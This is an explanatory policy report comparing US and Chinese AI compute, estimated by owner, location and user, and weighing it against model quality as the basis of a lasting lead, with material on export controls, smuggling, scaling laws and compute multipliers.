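# Compute share versus model quality as the basis of a lasting AI lead

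## The claim and what it compares

The best American artificial intelligence (AI) models are more capable than China's, and the United States has several times as much capacity in the specialised chips that developers use to build and run such models. Since 2025, a number of analysts and AI companies have argued that the American advantage rests on the chips more than on having the best model at any given moment. The argument matters for policy because the US government restricts the sale of these chips to China and must repeatedly decide how strictly to do so. The argument's best-known proponents disagree about why chips matter and about which setbacks would amount to a defeat.

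### What AI chips do

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which a computer combines with an input, such as a question, to produce an output, such as an answer. Almost all of this work is multiplication and addition, and an AI chip does enormous numbers of these operations in parallel. People in the field call this kind of processing capacity "compute". The H800, which the American chip designer Nvidia made for the Chinese market, peaks at about 989 trillion operations a second. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) uses that figure to convert computation into dollars. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, and the paper assumes that the main stage of training reaches only 15 to 35 percent of the peak.

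A hypothetical training run of 3 × 10²⁴ operations needs about 3.4 million chip-hours on chips that reach a quarter of the H800's peak. A company with 10,000 chips finishes it in two weeks, while a company with 1,000 chips needs four and a half months to get the same model. A shortage of chips therefore limits how many such runs a company can make in a year and how large the largest can be, but the company can still train a particular model if the run is small enough to wait for.

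Developers divide their compute among training, experiments and inference. Training here means the final run that produces a released model. Experiments are the trial runs before it and other research work, such as generating artificial training data. Inference is running a finished model to answer requests or do work.

The final training run takes a small share of a developer's R&D compute spending. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development (R&D) in 2024, and that 9.6 percent of this went to final runs. For two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, they estimate 22.6 and 12.3 percent, based on the companies' stock-market filings from about the same period. These are shares of spending, and an idle chip costs as much as a busy one, so the shares of actual computation may differ. Epoch AI, in *Introducing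 the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), estimated that inference took roughly half of OpenAI's compute in 2025. If final runs still took 9.6 percent of R&D compute that year, they used about a twentieth of the company's total.

The reported training cost of a single model is a poor guide to the compute used to develop and run it. When the Chinese company DeepSeek reported a training cost of about $5 million, Gregory Allen, an analyst who testified to a US House committee in 2025, objected that the figure left out the hundreds of experiments before the final run and all the inference after it.

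The US export controls that began in October 2022 restrict sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, as CSIS explains in *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*. The first rule set limits on processing power and on the speed of a chip's connection to other chips, and Nvidia designed the H800, with its slower connections, to stay within them. Washington banned the H800 in 2023, but in December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China its second-best chip in return for a payment to the government. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) sets out the legal questions this raises. Since November 19, 2026, data centres abroad have needed a licence for advanced chips if they supply "significant" compute to Chinese companies,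 according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

### Three things that "lead" can mean

A country has a lead in quality if its best model can do more than anyone else's today. Analysts often express this as a capability lag, the number of months the other country's best models take to reach the same level. A country has a lead in capacity if it can build more models and run more copies of them. A durable lead is one that a determined rival cannot remove within a few years, or that grows by itself.

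Suppose country A has 100,000 chips and a model that completes 80 of every 100 tasks. Country B has a million chips and a model that completes 70. Each country gives half of its chips to inference, each chip runs ten copies of the model, and each copy attempts one task an hour. Country A then completes 400,000 tasks an hour and country B completes 3.5 million. For office work, B is far ahead. But if only A's model can find the flaws in B's power-grid software, B cannot make up for that by running more copies of its own model.

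Neither fact determines who is ahead five years later. B might use its spare chips for experiments and larger training runs and overtake A's model within a year. A might build chip factories and match B's stock in four years, which would make B's lead in capacity real but temporary. Or A's better model might speed up A's research so much that B never catches up, despite having more chips.

The actual contest is less evenly split than the example, because the United States leads in both model quality and compute. In November 2026, Dan Wang estimated in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* that the United States was six to nine months ahead in models and had about seven times China's compute. The argument is over which lead the country should rely on, and whether a lead in one becomes a lead in the other.

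### Four versions of the claim

DeepSeek's releases around the turn of 2025 came close to American models in some respects, at lower cost. Dario Amodei, who runs Claude's American developer, Anthropic, responded in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025) to the suggestion that this weakened the case for restricting chips. He argued that cheaper methods do not reduce the demand for chips, because developers put every saving into smarter models. He wrote that AI surpassing almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. He expected American companies to have those chips. If China had them too, such AI would exist there as well (a "bipolar" world, in his terms) rather than only in the United States and allied countries (a "unipolar" one). He treated chips as a means to better models, writing that companies in democracies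 "must have better models" than those in China. He also saw at least a possibility that AI that helps build better AI would turn a temporary lead into a durable one.

Three months later, Lennart Heim, a researcher at the policy institute RAND, argued instead in *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) that total compute was a better measure of leadership than model quality. He expected Chinese models to match American ones before the end of the year and advised Washington not to panic about it. He compared a country with limited compute to a manufacturer with few production lines, which can still make one excellent flagship product but cannot make many products, or make them cheaply. He also described AI systems as "virtual employees" whose number depends on the chips available to run them, so a country with ten times the compute can employ ten times as many. If training runs kept growing,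 he thought, the shortage of chips might eventually hold back China's best models too.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, puts the claim most bluntly in *Why America Wins*, also from 2025: "it all comes down to compute". The paper defends the group's own scenario, in which China stays three to six months behind through 2028. It compares the compute inside single projects, since a country's total is scattered among many companies. In the scenario, China pools most of its chips in one national effort, and a fivefold American advantage shrinks to one and a half or two times between the largest projects. The argument depends on when AI begins to improve itself rapidly. If that does not happen until the 2030s, the group agrees that China "will be in a strong position".

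The most ambitious version of the claim is Anthropic's *2028*, published in May 2026, which adds a feedback loop. More compute allows more experiments, experiments lead to better algorithms, and better algorithms make every chip more productive. The loop speeds up once AI models do much of the research. In the company's words, "compute advantage compounds into algorithmic advantage", which then becomes a durable lead. *2028* presents as the expected outcome what Amodei had offered as a possibility sixteen months earlier. It names four fronts of competition (intelligence, adoption at home, distribution abroad and political resilience) and calls intelligence, meaning the capability of a country's best models, the most important, so it does not rank compute above model quality.

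### Where the versions disagree

Heim contrasts compute with model quality, whereas Amodei and Anthropic value compute because it produces quality. If a Chinese model matched the best American one tomorrow and chip stocks stayed the same, Heim would consider this the expected result and the United States still ahead. For Amodei and Anthropic, the chips would have failed to produce a lead in quality, and that would need explaining. Anthropic's explanation is that Chinese developers stay close by smuggling chips, renting them in other countries, and using distillation, which is the training of a model on the outputs of a stronger one. This may well be right, but it makes the claim about compute harder to test, because almost any Chinese success can be attributed to these methods.

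The three arguments also depend on different quantities. Amodei's depends on whether a country reaches a threshold of millions of chips, Heim's on a ratio, and the AI Futures Project's on the size of the largest project. If China had 3 million leading chips and the United States had 30 million, the world would be bipolar by Amodei's threshold, but the United States would still have Heim's tenfold advantage.

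Some writers convert between leads in compute and leads in model quality. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (Astral Codex Ten, November 2025), Scott Alexander equates a tenfold compute advantage with a lead of one to two years. Such a conversion treats compute and model quality as two measures of the same lead. It holds only if model quality closely tracks compute, which is one of the points in dispute.

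The best reason for ranking compute share above model quality is that a rival can copy a model but not a data centre. Parrack (2026) makes this case in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research group Forethought. A lead in models is close to illusory, Parrack argues, if distillation or the theft of model parameters could wipe it out overnight, whereas the lead in compute is several years. Parrack concludes that the United States can risk slowing its most advanced research for the sake of safety. According to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026), Anthropic and many advocates of a hard line on China think the country can take that risk only if tighter controls slow China at the same time.

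### Who is speaking

Anthropic sells AI models in competition with Chinese companies. In its paper, the company asks for tighter chip controls and a law clarifying that distillation attacks are illegal. Both would hold back its rivals. Amodei's essay and the company's paper come from the same source, so their agreement is not independent support.

Nvidia has the opposite interest, since every restriction reduces its sales, and Alexander accuses it of constantly lobbying for permission to sell to China. Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, is the best-known opponent of tighter controls. According to Rhodium Group's summary of the position, tighter controls would speed up China's move to its own chips and give up the chance to keep it dependent on American ones. The belief that compute decides everything benefits a chip maker, but it also leads to the restrictions that hurt its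 business.

The research groups are not necessarily neutral, even though they have no chips or models to sell. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* lists RAND among the organisations that appear to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking on China, and notes that RAND received money from the foundation Open Philanthropy. The AI Futures Project says it worries most about AI escaping human control and would rather the two countries stopped racing.

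The argument also appears in Chinese commentary. DoNews' June 2026 business column *中美AI对弈之下的算力难题* (roughly, "The compute problem in the AI contest between China and the US") blames a Chinese lag of about eight months on the lack of high-end chips.

### What has to be true

The full claim is that the United States has a lasting AI lead because it has more compute, and that export controls protect that lead. The claim depends on six premises, and hardly anyone relies on all of them equally.

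1. **Compute is measurable, and the American share is much larger.** Every version needs this. The answer depends on whether one counts chips by owner, by location or by user: OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, as Epoch AI points out, and Chinese companies rent chips abroad.
2. **More compute produces better models.** Amodei and Anthropic cannot do without this premise. Heim mostly can. Developers with few chips can make up part of the shortfall by using them more efficiently, as Epoch AI argues in *Keeping up with the GPTs*.
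3. **More compute multiplies the use a country gets from its models.** Heim's virtual employees depend on it. Alexander is a partial dissenter: he thinks China could put weaker models to work sooner in factories and drones, and gain more from them.
4. **Compute governs the pace of research once AI does the research.** Without this, Anthropic's loop does not compound.
5. **The advantage in compute lasts.** China must not be able to make enough good chips of its own before the lead has done its work.
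6. **Export controls determine how much compute China has.** They are not the only limit. Brookings, in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, also points to money: Alibaba plans to invest some $53 billion in AI over three years, and Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. To the extent that Chinese companies could not afford more chips anyway, the controls explain less of the gap.

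## How much of the world's AI compute each country has

Five American companies own about fourteen times as much AI compute as all Chinese companies together. The United States hosts about seven times as much as China. Chinese developers also rent chips abroad, and if those chips count as Chinese, the American advantage at the end of 2025 was probably no more than six to one. All three ratios rest on estimates from 2026. They differ mainly because they measure different things, but all three support the premise that the American share is much larger. The size of the gap matters to anyone who, like Heim, measures leadership by the ratio.

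### Units

AI chips differ so much in speed that counting them is misleading. Researchers therefore convert a mixed stock into the number of Nvidia H100s, a chip from 2022, that would have the same total rated speed. For each type of chip, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* divides the peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. (8-bit operations use numbers stored in eight binary digits, a low precision that is fast and often good enough for AI.) Google's TPUv7 does about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

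Converting chips to H100-equivalents shrinks China's stock considerably. After Washington tightened its export rules in October 2023, Nvidia designed a much slower chip, the H20, for Chinese customers, who bought about 1.5 million of them. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* (spring 2026) counts these as only 224,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that China has 18 percent of the world's AI chips but only about 10 percent of the compute, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成* (roughly, "The US alone holds over 70 percent of global AI compute"), a 2026 article from the Taiwanese news service SunMedia.

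Some recent estimates instead use the B300, an Nvidia chip from 2025, as the unit. Its rated 8-bit speed is about the same as the B200's, which ChinaTalk counts as roughly 2.5 H100s, so a million B300-equivalents are about 2.5 million H100-equivalents.

Both units measure rated speed, which can differ from how much useful work a chip does. ChinaTalk points out that the H20 may serve users better than an H100, despite its lower rated speed, because its memory is fast. Rated speed can also overstate a chip's usefulness. Huawei's Ascend chips, the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's, may not reach their rated speed in practice, and their software is less mature.

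### Owned, located or used

Suppose an American cloud company installs 10,000 chips in Malaysia and rents them to a Chinese developer. The chips are American by owner, Malaysian by location and Chinese by user. All three classifications are correct, but anyone compiling a table of national shares has to choose one.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) counts AI chips by owner. Epoch uses each chip maker's revenue to estimate how many chips it sold, then divides them among buyers using company filings and analysts' estimates. The total is about 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together own over 70 percent of these, and Google alone owns about a quarter of the total. Chinese companies own just over 5 percent.

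This method is the most orderly of the three, but it leaves out much of China's compute. It omits smuggled chips and any compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, it covers only the five largest chip designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei), so it misses the smaller Chinese makers. It also doesn't show where the chips are, since American companies build many data centres in other countries.

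*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) counts compute by location, using a list of over 500 AI supercomputers around the world. To be included, a system needed at least 1 percent of the leading system's performance when it began running. About 75 percent of the listed capacity was in the United States and 15 percent in China. The AI Futures Project, citing this list, gave the same figures for 2024 and put the rest of the world at 10 percent.

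Epoch AI later used customs records to estimate each country's share. Nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging, the step that turns finished silicon into a usable component, so trade data show where they go next. Including China's own production, *Geopolitics of AI* puts 72 percent of the compute acquired since 2022 in the United States and about 10 percent in China.

A count by location includes chips that foreigners use in the host country and leaves out chips that its own developers use abroad. Smuggling also makes the count less accurate. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

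A count by user is the most relevant to the argument, because a developer can train a model on rented chips as well as on its own. It is also the hardest count to make. ChinaTalk asked all four major American cloud providers what percentage of their compute serves Chinese companies, and none would answer. Its analyst added up every source he could find and estimated 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. The most recent estimate, Pilz and Khan's *How to Increase America's AI Lead Over China* (December 2026), compares the two countries both by location and by user.

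China's government put the country's AI capacity at 788 EFLOPS in June 2025, according to *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025). One EFLOPS is a billion billion operations a second. The figure is for 16-bit operations, which are more precise and slower than 8-bit ones.

| Source | Date of the figure | Counted by | Coverage and unit | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | 2024 | Country | Advanced chips suitable for AI | about 75% | about 15% |
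| *Trends in AI Supercomputers* | April 2025 | Location | Over 500 systems, 10–20% of existing capacity | about 75% | about 15% |
| Chinese officials, in Tao | June 2025 | Location | National capacity, 16-bit operations | – | 788 EFLOPS |
| Epoch AI, owners | End of 2025 | Owner | Sales of five chip designers, H100-equivalents; no smuggled or rented chips | over 70% (five companies) | just over 5% |
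| ChinaTalk | About the end of 2025 | User | All known sources, H100-equivalents | – | 2.8 million (1.8–4.8 million), about 14% |
| Epoch AI, imports | 2022 to 2026 | Location | Customs records plus Chinese production | 72% | about 10% |
| Pilz and Khan | End of 2026, projected | Location | Ratio of national totals | 11 | 1 |
| Pilz and Khan | End of 2026, projected | User | Ratio of national totals | 8.1 | 1 |

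### Why China's share can be 5 percent or 15

The 15 percent figure comes from a list of supercomputers that Pilz and colleagues estimate covers only 10 to 20 percent of existing capacity. The shares are reliable only if the rest is divided in about the same way, and China may have a larger share of the rest. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) used Epoch AI's data on such systems and treated the Chinese figures as a lower bound, because the data include only verified systems and China discloses little. If the list contained 16 percent of American capacity but only 8 percent of Chinese capacity, a ratio of five to one on the list would be two and a half to one in reality.

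That correction would raise China's share, so it cannot explain how other researchers arrived at 5 percent. The dates of the estimates explain more. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, so a country had to triple its own stock that year to keep a constant share. A country that started the year with 15 percent and added no chips would have ended it with 5 percent. China did buy and make chips in 2025, but the example shows how quickly a share goes out of date.

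The rest of the difference comes from what the ownership count omits. ChinaTalk's separate estimates make it possible to put the missing pieces back one at a time, using Epoch AI's 20 million as the world total:

| Source of Chinese compute | H100-equivalents | Running total | Share of 20 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from Nvidia and AMD | 460,000 | 0.46 million | 2.3% |
| Huawei's chips | 701,000 | 1.16 million | 5.8% |
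| Chips from other Chinese makers | 204,000 | 1.36 million | 6.8% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 1.82 million | 9.1% |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 2.84 million | 14.2% |

The first two rows correspond to Epoch AI's ownership count and give nearly the same result. The first four rows roughly cover the compute located in China. Their total is 9 percent, close to the 10 percent that Epoch AI later obtained from customs records. Adding rentals brings the share to about 14 percent. China's share at the end of 2025 can therefore be described as 5 percent if that means recorded ownership, or 15 percent if it means use. The larger number is close to the 2024 estimate partly by luck, because that estimate came from a list of supercomputers and was not designed to measure rentals.

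The ratio between the countries also depends on how compute is counted. If Chinese developers use 2.8 million of 20 million H100-equivalents, everyone else has 17.2 million. Even if all of that were available to Americans, their advantage would be about six to one. Critics and supporters of export controls can each cite a defensible ratio, and a ratio is of little use without its method of counting.

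### The smuggled and rented chips

The last two rows of that table hold more than half of the Chinese total, and they are much the least certain.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates chip smuggling into China in two ways. On the export side, it adds up the cases in indictments and investigative journalism, which come to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Two cases account for most of these. Prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware, and Bloomberg found that the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed had tens of thousands fewer chips in its data centres than it had imported. The report lowers the totals to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, then raises them to allow for undetected smuggling. On the Chinese side, it multiplies the number of black-market vendors by the volume each one handles.

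The export-side estimate of smuggled chips has a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents, and the market-side estimate has a median of about 700,000. The combined estimate is 660,000, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Smuggled chips would be about a third of the compute in China at the median, and more than half at the upper end of the range.

The agreement between the two sides is only partly reassuring, because the export estimate depends heavily on the proportion of smuggling that is detected. The report's central guess of about a quarter is drawn from evidence on tax evasion and corporate fraud, and there is no particular reason to expect chip smugglers to be caught at the same rate. ChinaTalk's lower figure of 452,000 is not a fully independent check either, since both estimates build on earlier work by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.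 They differ mostly in how many of the chips they assume are Nvidia's newest.

*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), written for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, gives a later, higher estimate of the restricted Nvidia chips that ended up in China, at more than 1.5 gigawatts of electrical power. OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 corresponded to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, so 1.5 gigawatts with a similar mix of chips would be about 1.3 million, towards the top of Epoch AI's range. Some of the difference may come from smuggling during 2026, which Epoch AI's estimate does not cover.

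Rented compute is even harder to estimate. ChinaTalk's estimate of about 1 million H100-equivalents has a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million, and the largest unknown is a single cluster that ByteDance, TikTok's owner, uses with Oracle in Johor, Malaysia. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, started with the 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide and subtracted sales to China, sales to companies that rent nothing out, and the compute that American developers had already reserved. That left about 9 million, the most that Chinese companies could in principle have rented. Reported deals came to only 670,000, and King thinks the true figure is probably near that.

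The 9 million figure is an upper limit on supply, not an estimate of use. If Chinese companies rented that much, they would have more than half of the world's AI compute, and cloud companies would have almost no other customers. The lower figure is probably somewhat too low, because it includes only what journalists and companies have disclosed.

ChinaTalk also doubts that Chinese developers can use rented chips for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data over long distances. A reader objected that the delay is no obstacle and that Chinese rules on sending user data abroad matter more. The reader seems to be right about the delay, because training needs very fast connections between the chips in a data centre, but the researchers who start the run can be anywhere. A better reason for doubt is that many small rentals in different places do not form one large cluster. The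 compute in Johor could train a large model, while the same number of chips spread across twenty data centres would be more useful for experiments and inference.

### A check against China's official figure

China's official total of 788 EFLOPS can be used to check Epoch AI's estimate without relying on Nvidia's accounts or smuggling cases. An H100 performs about 0.99 PFLOPS at 16-bit precision, so 788 EFLOPS (788,000 PFLOPS) equals about 0.8 million H100-equivalents in June 2025. Epoch AI's estimate for the end of that year is 1 million, or 5 percent of 20 million. The research firm IDC expected China to reach 1,037 EFLOPS by then, which is about 1.05 million H100-equivalents and close to Epoch AI's estimate.

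This makes a very large error in the sales count unlikely. If China had 5 million H100-equivalents at home, its officials would have had to overlook most of them, and they have little reason to understate what they have built. But we can't tell from the match whether the right number is 0.8 million or 1.8 million. Tao reports that the central government encourages building ahead of demand and that more than 30 cities are developing AI computing centres, so some of the official capacity may be idle. It is also unclear whether that capacity includes smuggled chips. The conversion also assumes that the chips run twice as fast at 8-bit precision as at 16-bit, which is true of the H100 but not of some older chips.

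A ChinaTalk reader cited a later official figure of 1,590 EFLOPS for China's AI compute by the end of 2025, from a speech on the website of the country's National Data Administration. If that is also at 16-bit precision, it equals 1.6 million H100-equivalents, much closer to ChinaTalk's 1.8 million for all chips inside China than to Epoch AI's count of recorded purchases. It would also mean that national capacity doubled in six months and exceeded IDC's forecast by half. That is possible, but it seems at least as likely that officials changed what they count.

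Heim's RAND paper contains another figure of about a million, but it isn't further confirmation. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made about 3 million dies, the pieces of silicon at the heart of a chip, for Huawei through a Chinese intermediary. Heim equates them with about 1 million H100s. If Huawei had already built all of them into working chips by June 2025, they alone would have exceeded the whole official total, without counting the hundreds of thousands of H100-equivalents that China had legally bought from Nvidia.

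Huawei evidently had not turned all the dies it got from TSMC into working chips. ChinaTalk, using Epoch AI's data, counts about 600,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910B chips, which contain one die each, and 650,000 of its 910C chips, which contain two. That makes 1.9 million dies. Even if TSMC made all of these, over a million others it supplied were still in storage or had failed in production. Heim's figure therefore measures a stock of parts, while the official figure measures machines installed by the middle of the year and Epoch AI's measures purchases through the end of the year. It is largely a coincidence that the three are close. Heim's figure is more useful for showing that one breach of the export rules supplied parts for about as much compute as Epoch AI found in all of China's recorded purchases.

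### The position at the end of 2026

Pilz and Khan project that at the end of 2026 the United States will host about 11 times as much AI compute as China, and that American users will have 8.1 times as much as Chinese users. In their projection, Chinese users rent a third of their compute abroad, close to the share in ChinaTalk's estimate a year earlier.

If a third of the compute Chinese companies can use is abroad, renting gives them 50% more than China has at home. That alone would reduce the American lead from 11:1 to about 7.3:1. The actual ratio is 8.1:1, which suggests that American companies also use a fair amount of compute outside the United States.

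Epoch AI's customs data give a US-to-China ratio of only about seven to one by location. The difference is partly due to timing, because Epoch AI's figure covers everything since 2022 and the American share has been growing. SunMedia reports that the American share of newly acquired compute reached 78 percent in the first half of 2026. But at 11 to 1, an American share of 78 percent would leave China with just 7 percent, so the two estimates probably also differ in method. Parrack used nine to one in October 2026, and Dan Wang estimated seven to one in November. A reasonable single estimate for late 2026 is eight or nine to one by user, though it is probably off by a few points in either direction.

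The rented third is also the easiest part for the US government to cut off. The November 2026 licence rule for data centres abroad could move the ratio by user towards the ratio by location, depending on how many licences the government grants and how well it enforces the rule.

### Concentration

A country with less compute could still have the largest single project if it combined its resources and its rival did not. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, China does combine its resources, and the largest American project's compute advantage over the largest Chinese one shrinks to one and a half or two times.

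The group assumed that China has 15% of the world's AI compute and in 2026 begins to gather 10% of the world's AI compute into one project. It assumed that the United States has 75%, but estimated in 2025 that the best-equipped American company had only 10% to 15%, and expected the leading company to have 15% to 20% by 2026 or 2027. The group considered these assumptions cautious because in them China centralises its compute quickly and almost completely, while the United States hardly centralises at all.

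Nothing in the estimates for 2026 suggests that China has concentrated most of its compute in a single national project. Pilz and Khan give Seed, ByteDance's AI research division, about 350,000 B300-equivalents, and DeepSeek about 35,000. OpenAI and Anthropic each have about 1.8 million, which is about five times as much as Seed and fifty times as much as DeepSeek. Parrack assumed a smaller ratio, about 3.5 to 1, between a leading American developer and a Chinese counterpart. These estimates could miss a secret national project, but one that had taken two thirds of the country's compute would have left ByteDance with much less than Pilz and Khan estimate.

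Pilz and Khan also compare the five best-equipped developers in each country and find a US-to-China ratio of 10 to 1, with a range of 6 to 18. That is slightly higher than the national ratio by user. If China were concentrating its compute more than the United States, the ratio between the top developers would be lower than the national one. The range is too wide to conclude that Chinese compute is less concentrated, but the estimate doesn't support the idea that China makes up for a small total by concentrating it. ByteDance is a partial exception, with so much more compute than DeepSeek that the ratio between the two countries' leading developers is only half the ratio between their top fives.

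The possibility remains open, though, and the figures for the end of 2025 show how much difference it could make. Epoch AI estimated the compute that five American developers used in December of that year:

| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
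| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

Two thirds of the 2.8 million ChinaTalk found for China is about 1.9 million, slightly more than OpenAI had. So a Chinese merger on the scenario's scale could have produced the largest AI project in the world at that date, even though the US had more total compute. That possibility is the best argument against relying on national ratios.

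Such a Chinese project would face practical limits. Over a third of the 2.8 million H100-equivalents were abroad, controlled by companies that might have to cut China off. Without them, a project using two thirds of China's compute would have 1.2 million, about as much as Anthropic had. The chips in China were a mixture of Nvidia, Huawei and other makes spread across many sites, which would complicate a single training run, though it would matter less for experiments or inference. China's largest sites are also comparatively small. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The United States could also pool its compute. The five developers in the table had a total of 6.1 million H100-equivalents, more than three times as much as the hypothetical Chinese project.

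American developers could also grow without merging, because others use most of the world's compute. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation at the end of 2025, assuming chips enter use three months after sale. The five developers' 6.1 million is 38 percent of that. If the delay is six months, only 12 million were in operation and the five developers' share was about half, but Epoch AI thinks the share was probably lower. Google owned far more compute than any other company, but its AI division, Google DeepMind, probably used less than half of it. The rest served Google's cloud customers and internal systems, such as those that choose advertisements and videos. Smaller developers and companies running open-weight models use much of what remains.

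Some of this compute is already moving between companies. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents that xAI had built for its own models. Epoch AI illustrates how such deals could concentrate compute in two companies. If OpenAI and Anthropic have a fifth of the world's compute and quadruple their own each year while the total triples, their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 percent within five. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as the world's supply of chips.

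The first year does not clearly follow that path. Pilz and Khan's figure of 1.8 million B300-equivalents for each of the two companies equals about 4.5 million H100-equivalents. If the world's operating stock tripled to 48 million H100-equivalents in 2026, roughly as Epoch AI expected in May, the two companies together have about 19 percent of it, almost the same share as a year earlier. The comparison mixes two sets of estimates, so a small rise or fall could easily go unnoticed. These estimates suggest that the leading American developer has about 9 percent of the world's compute, well below the 15 to 20 percent that the AI Futures Project expected for 2026 or 2027.

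### How the 2025 forecast has held up

The AI Futures Project also predicted in 2025 that the 75 to 15 split would stay about the same through 2027. Its reasoning was that Chinese companies were spending about a quarter as much on AI chips as American ones, and that export controls, by its tentative estimate, made each unit of compute 60 percent more expensive for them. Together these figures imply that the United States was adding about 6.4 times as much compute as China, not far from the fivefold advantage it already had.

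With a year to go, the forecast for the United States looks accurate. Epoch AI's figures for the American share by location are 72 percent since 2022 and 78 percent for the first half of 2026. The forecast for China looks too high. China's share by location is about 10 percent. By user, the United States has 8.1 times as much compute as China, so China's share would be less than 12 percent even if no other country had any.

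Some of that apparent decline comes from comparing different methods, but Epoch AI, using a single method, also found that the share owned by Chinese companies had fallen over time. It also found that the American share of new compute was higher in 2026 than its average since 2022. The AI Futures Project expected the gap to hold steady, but it has grown.

This is hard to reverse quickly because total compute is growing so fast. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power sold each quarter has grown about two and a half times a year since 2024. Most of the compute that will exist at the end of 2027 has therefore not yet been sold, and national shares then will depend mainly on who gets the new chips. A large change in what China can buy, rent or make could still make the forecast wrong in the other direction.

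## What extra compute does for the quality of a model

The American advantage in compute, eight or nine to one when counted by user, matters to Amodei and Anthropic only if it produces better models. It does, but each further step in quality takes several times as much compute as the step before. Better methods also keep lowering the compute needed for any given level of quality. On plausible figures, a developer with ten times its rival's compute is about ten months ahead.

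### Scaling laws

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. This stage is pre-training, and the measure of error is the loss, which falls as the predictions improve. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that relates the loss to compute. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, use this one, where C is the number of operations in the run:

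L = 1070 / C^0.155 + 1.7

The 1.7 represents the unpredictability of text, which no model can remove. The other term is avoidable error, which is 0.20 for a run of 10²⁴ operations, 0.14 for 10²⁵ and 0.10 for 10²⁶. Every tenfold increase in compute removes about 30 percent of the remaining avoidable error, and halving it takes almost 90 times as much compute.

Loss is a poor guide to what a model can do, so people usually look at test scores. As compute multiplies, a typical score rises slowly, then steeply, then flattens near 100 percent. In the steep part, multiplying compute by a given factor adds roughly the same number of points each time. Amodei gives an invented example in which a $1 million model solves 20 percent of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40 percent and a $100 million model 60 percent. He thinks a factor of ten may be the difference between an undergraduate's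 skill and a PhD's. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that an index combining many tests also rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute.

Scaling laws describe what happens when a developer uses more compute with the same method. A developer with less compute can still produce the better model if its methods or data are good enough.

### Compute multipliers

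Amodei calls an improvement in method or hardware a "compute multiplier". With a 2x multiplier, a model that solves 40 percent of the coding tasks costs $5 million instead of $10 million. He writes that every leading company regularly finds multipliers of about 1.2x, sometimes one of 2x, and once in a while one of 10x.

In 2020 his team estimated that better algorithms made training 1.68 times as efficient each year. By January 2025 he guessed about 4x. That guess seems to include cheaper hardware, which Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson put at 1.4x a year. Dividing that out leaves about 2.9x, close to the 2.8x for algorithms that they take from earlier work by Ho and colleagues. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives higher estimates of 4x to 8x, but some of its ranges run from 1x or 2x up to 10x. Anything from 2x to 8x a year is defensible.

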